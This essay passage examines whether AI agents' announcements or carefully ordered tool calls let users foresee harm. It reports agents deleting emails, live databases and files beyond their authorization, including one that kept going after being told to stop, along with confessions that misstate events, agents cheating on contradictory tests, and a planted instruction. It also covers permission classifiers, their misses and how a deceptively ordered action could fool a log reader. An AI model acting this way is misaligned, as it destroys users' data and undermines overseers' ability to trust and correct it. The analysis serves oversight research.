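|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Suggestions for emails to archive or delete, with no action until approved | Began deleting emails | That it remembered the instruction and had violated it |
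| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in a test environment | Deleted the live database and its backups | That it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment |
| Project files, September 2026 | A rebuilt test copy, with the originals left alone | Deleted 48,218 live files | "I broke something" |
| Lecture notes, November 2026 | Renumbered pages | Deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus | That it had been careless |

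These cases bear on how much an announcement could have achieved, though they don't count against the truth of agents' announcements. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. His agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with a login credential. It looked for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. If the agent had announced the step and taken it in the same turn, Crane would have had no time to object. His newest usable backup was three months old, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered its data.

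Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had time to object but couldn't immediately stop her agent. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she saw OpenClaw deleting her email and told it to stop, but it kept going. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The Uptake premise requires the user to understand a warning in time, but that understanding helps only if the user can then stop the agent.

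In the September case, even a truthful announcement might have told the user little. A developer had given Claude Code eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went well. The last, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The copy contained 614 directory links, which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the links and deleted everything it found there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds and notes that the original Reddit post is no longer up, which makes the story harder to check.

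The agent was supposed to remove only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,500 files it deleted. If it had announced "I'll clear the old test copy first", it would have described the command accurately but left out 87% of the deletions, the same kind of failure as in Gupta's case. A quick check afterwards might also have missed the loss, because Git, the program that kept the project's history, could still list thousands of file names after their contents were gone. The agent reported the damage at once, telling the developer to stop and read its message.

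William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recovered his lecture notes through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### What the confessions are worth

The agents' apologies attracted much of the attention. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Crane presented his agent's explanation as a written admission of which safety rules it had ignored, though Futurism cautioned that his account relied heavily on that explanation. A model asked why it did something generates its answer from the text in its context, which by then includes evidence of the damage and messages from an upset user. The answer may therefore fit the events without describing what caused them.

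Users can check some parts of an agent's confession. Crane could confirm that the agent had made the call to delete the volume and that the rule it quoted resembled Cursor's published instructions, but not that it had "guessed" anything. Gemini CLI's confession was wrong about what had happened to the user's files. A comment on Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, quotes the agent as writing that it had sent them to "an unknown location". Gupta found that the files had overwritten one another, so a user who believed the agent could have spent hours searching for files that no longer existed.

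OpenClaw's reply is doubtful for another reason. SmarterArticles suggests that Yue's instruction dropped out of the agent's working text when the software condensed her large inbox to fit. If so, the agent's later statement that it remembered the instruction doesn't show whether it still had the instruction when it began deleting emails.

A diagnosis based on the log is more useful than an account of what the agent was thinking. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how a Claude Code session deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude pointed to a command in the log, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes three project folders and then `~/`, the user's entire home folder. Anyone who knows the notation can verify this by reading the command.

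### Why incidents cannot give rates

Nobody knows how many similar sessions ended well, so these incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Those that reach the press also tend to involve dramatic losses and users who post about them. The AI Incident Database holds five reports on the Replit deletion and one on the Gemini CLI loss, a difference that reflects press attention rather than frequency. Many false statements never become incidents because nobody discovers them. If Lemkin had believed what the agent told him about rollback, his case would have been recorded as a permanent loss that the agent reported honestly.

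In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure a related problem, how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. They collected 44 documented cases and acknowledge that these may reflect which failures people record and share. They then expanded the cases into 286 tasks, each with a list of actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The software does not block unauthorized actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them.

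The researchers ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1%, compared with 19.3%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorized actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted an instruction (17.6%). A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorization.

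Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That goes too far, because they built the tasks from known failures and put the agent under pressure in each, and everyday work probably gives agents fewer reasons to overstep. On the other hand, they counted only the actions listed for each task and limited runs to five minutes, so the study could miss other kinds of overreach, especially in long tasks.

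The 19.2% is the share of runs in which agents overstepped, whether or not they misled the user. It would include an agent that announced the forum post and then made it, but not one that lied about authorized work. The finding closest to announcements concerns agents that asked the user something before finishing, which they did in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may have prevented some violations, or agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, which real users do not always do.

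## What revealing actions would look like in software

In several of these incidents, an agent destroyed something before its user could tell what it was doing. An agent could instead order its work so that the user can see its purpose in time to stop it.

The robot measure that compares an action's likelihood under the real goal and the most confusable alternative needs two changes to fit tool calls. First, it should compare the real goal only with the goals the user fears, since those are the only ones someone reading a log needs to tell it apart from. Second, the agent has a firmer deadline for revealing its goal, which is the first step that nobody can undo. A revealing agent would therefore prefer a way of doing the task whose early tool calls, made before that step, are likely under its real goal and unlikely under the feared ones.

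*Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or impractical, and gives the example of deleting unique data that has no backup. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its system works out how to undo a proposed tool call and shows the user those steps before they approve the call.

Many early tool calls reveal almost nothing about what an agent intends. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions with nearly two million tool calls, agents often begin by reading and searching files, and make more edits later. In the auth.ts task, an agent would read the test file whether it meant to repair the code or loosen the test. This ambiguity does little harm because reading changes nothing, but the first edit needs to show what the agent intends.

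### Replacing a database table

Suppose a user asks an agent to replace the table "customers" in a MySQL database with corrected data from a file. The user's fear is that the agent will destroy the records. One way to do the task takes three calls:

1. Drop (delete) the old table.
2. Create an empty table with the same name.
3. Load the file into it.

Another way takes four:

1. Create a second table, "customers_new".
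2. Load the file into it.
3. Compare the number of rows in the two tables.
4. Rename the old table "customers_old" and give the new one its name.

Suppose a reader initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be replacing a table or destroying it. To work out when the reader could tell which, we can use invented probabilities. A replacing agent drops the table first with probability 0.30 and creates a second table first with probability 0.60, compared with 0.90 and 0.02 for a destroying agent. After a drop, a replacing agent creates an empty table with probability 0.95 and a destroying agent with probability 0.10. Whichever step comes first, a replacing agent loads data into a new table with probability 0.95 and a destroying agent with probability 0.05.

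| Calls made | Belief in replacement, drop first | Old records in the database? | Belief in replacement, copy first | Old records in the database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | No | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.76 | No | Over 0.99 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.98 | No | Over 0.99 | Yes |
| 4 | | | Over 0.99 | Yes |

If the agent drops the table first, the reader becomes confident only at the third call, two calls after the records are gone. The reader needs only one call if the agent copies the table first, and the records are still there at the end. Copying first takes one extra call, or two if the agent later deletes the old table with the user's permission. The database also has to store both tables until the old one is deleted.

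The row count is more useful for catching mistakes than for revealing intent. It would expose a load that stopped halfway, much as a check for the missing folder would have saved Gupta's files. But equal counts don't prove that the contents are right, and corrected data may legitimately have fewer rows.

Engineers already work in this order for other reasons. MariaDB's documentation for *RENAME TABLE* shows how to swap in a new table and keep the old one as a backup with a single statement. If one of the renames fails, the database reverses the others. GitHub's *gh-ost*, a tool for changing the structure of tables in use, copies the data into a "ghost" table. Engineers can test the change on a replica and compare the two tables there, and can postpone the final swap until someone is available to watch. A similar tool, pt-online-schema-change, drops the original table by default, but only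 after the swap, according to its manual as hosted by Arch Linux.

Table names also affect how a reader interprets an action. According to PingCAP, a database company, gh-ost renames the original table as a "del" table, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of deletion. A name such as "customers_old" would be clearer.

The point of no return depends on the database. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* includes dropping a table, so the first order passes that point immediately. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* explains that such a change can be undone if it is part of a transaction, a group of commands that takes effect only when the user commits it. In PostgreSQL, then, an agent could drop the table first and still reveal its purpose in time if it opened a transaction and waited before committing. A reader of the log would have to know this to judge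 it correctly.

### Legible leaders in teams of artificial agents

No published experiment seems to have tested whether human readers understand a language-model agent sooner when it chooses revealing tool calls. The nearest evidence comes from simulated teams. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, paired a leader that knew the order of the team's targets with a follower that had to infer each target from the leader's moves. The leader took either the most efficient route or a legible one.

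In the first task, the two agents had to meet at each of six food items on a grid. Each kind of leader was tested in 250 simulations on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the sizes and saved only about one step on the other two. Their followers identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on the smaller grids, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest, where the leader has more room to choose a distinctive route.

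In the second task, the agents hunted seven prey that moved away from them. On the smallest grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps instead of 113. On the middle grid, followers still recognized the next target sooner, but the team finished no faster. On the largest, legible leaders had no advantage on either measure. Faria and colleagues suggest that the direct leader gave the prey less opportunity to cluster, and warn that transparency may help opponents. The simulated prey only kept their distance and did not infer the leader's target, so the disadvantage of legibility here probably came from slower routes rather than from revealing the target.

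The leaders and followers were trained programs, and the followers used Bayesian inference, which suits legible behaviour. The leader also had no way to announce its target, so the study doesn't compare actions with words.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) used language models as both actors and observers. In one repeated game without messages, the agents copied each other's last move but were out of step, and by round 20 both had stopped cooperating. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, then said they hoped to work together and mostly cooperated until the end. These are only two illustrative games, and an agent that can only cooperate or defect has little room to make a more revealing choice.

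### Presenting ordinary actions clearly

Designers can also improve how the software displays an agent's actions without changing the actions themselves. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless until the reader connects them with earlier steps. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look normal.

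Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. The last two screens contained the same facts. One listed events in time order. The other put the user's original restriction at the top and stated the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
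|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing people more facts. Organizing those facts by consequence was associated with a further drop, from 39 to 29 out of 120. The adjusted drop was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the new layout may have had no effect.

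The layout did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. They also approved slightly fewer safe requests with the layout. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably pay less attention.

Users also have to trust the summary of consequences. This summary came from software that tracks recorded events, whereas the green check marks in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could rest on the agent's own account. But the tracking software missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a wrong summary.

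The two approaches could work together. A revealing agent would write only the totals to the file it meant to send, so the reviewer would have fewer steps to follow.

### A reason for every command

Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, doubt that a tool call alone can show its purpose. A command that comments out line 22 of a test file could be an experiment or a way to disable the test. Their software therefore rejects any shell command unless the agent gives a reason and the command's type, such as "collect information" or "change state". It then compares the stated type with what the command did.

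In a trial of this approach, two models attempted programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The agents' stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of those runs. The software caught a false type in only three, all among the 44. In one stated reason, an agent openly described replacing a formula with a table of expected answers.

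This counts in favour of words, but the comparison with actions isn't fair. Agents did most of the cheating with file-editing tools, which didn't require them to declare a type, so the software had no declaration to check. The two human raters also judged only the calls that carried out a known cheat, whereas an auditor would first have to find those calls in runs of up to 144 calls.

The records already contain some revealing behaviour. Qwen3-235B, one of the models, ran a test or check immediately after 73% of its changes.

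### Extra cost

An extra call is worth making to protect a customer table, but it wastes time when the agent is renaming a variable. Extra steps don't help at all in some tasks, such as the intrusion-detection problems in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. Liu, Li and colleagues concluded from their robot studies that designers should tune legibility to the task instead of maximizing it. A sensible rule for software would be to take extra steps only before actions that are hard to undo.

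### When nobody is watching

Users seldom study each call as it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures are Anthropic's own and support its product.

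A revealing step can still help someone who doesn't see it in time to be warned. If the agent kept the old table, an auditor could compare it with the new one the next morning and restore the records. For this purpose, whether the evidence survives matters more than how early it appears.

A classifier can check an agent's tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its calls. The designers left out the agent's text so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When they included both the text and the results, the classifier became worse at catching agents that exceeded their authority.

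An agent cannot get the classifier's approval by announcing its intentions, so its choice of calls matters more. But the calls would show only that the agent had compared the row counts, not whether they matched. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. More revealing actions would do little to prevent that error, since the classifier had already identified what the agent was doing.

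### Goals too varied to list

A list of feared outcomes is more manageable than a list of everything an agent might be trying to do, which nobody could complete. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using untrusted code or services, and trying to bypass review.

A general list still misses whatever a particular user has forbidden. Sending a report to an auditor is normally fine, but in the invoice example the user had forbidden it. Hossain and colleagues' software caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it could consult such instructions. Without them, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. An agent choosing revealing actions would likewise have to work out from the request what the particular user fears.

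### Actions that mislead

An agent can also choose its actions to deceive, as with the robot paths in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) that head for a decoy before curving towards the real goal. In the database task, an agent could create and load a second table to look harmless, then drop both tables, which would fool a reader who had relaxed after the first call.

Besides informing the user, the copy-first order protects them by letting them restore the old table while it exists, even if the agent's announcement was false or nobody read the log. To destroy the records, the agent still has to issue a drop command, which the surrounding software can hold for approval.

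Dropping the table first would also be more informative if honest agents reliably avoided it. With the invented figures above, a destroying agent is three times as likely to do it as a replacing agent. If replacing agents did it only 1% of the time, a destroying agent would be 90 times as likely to do it.
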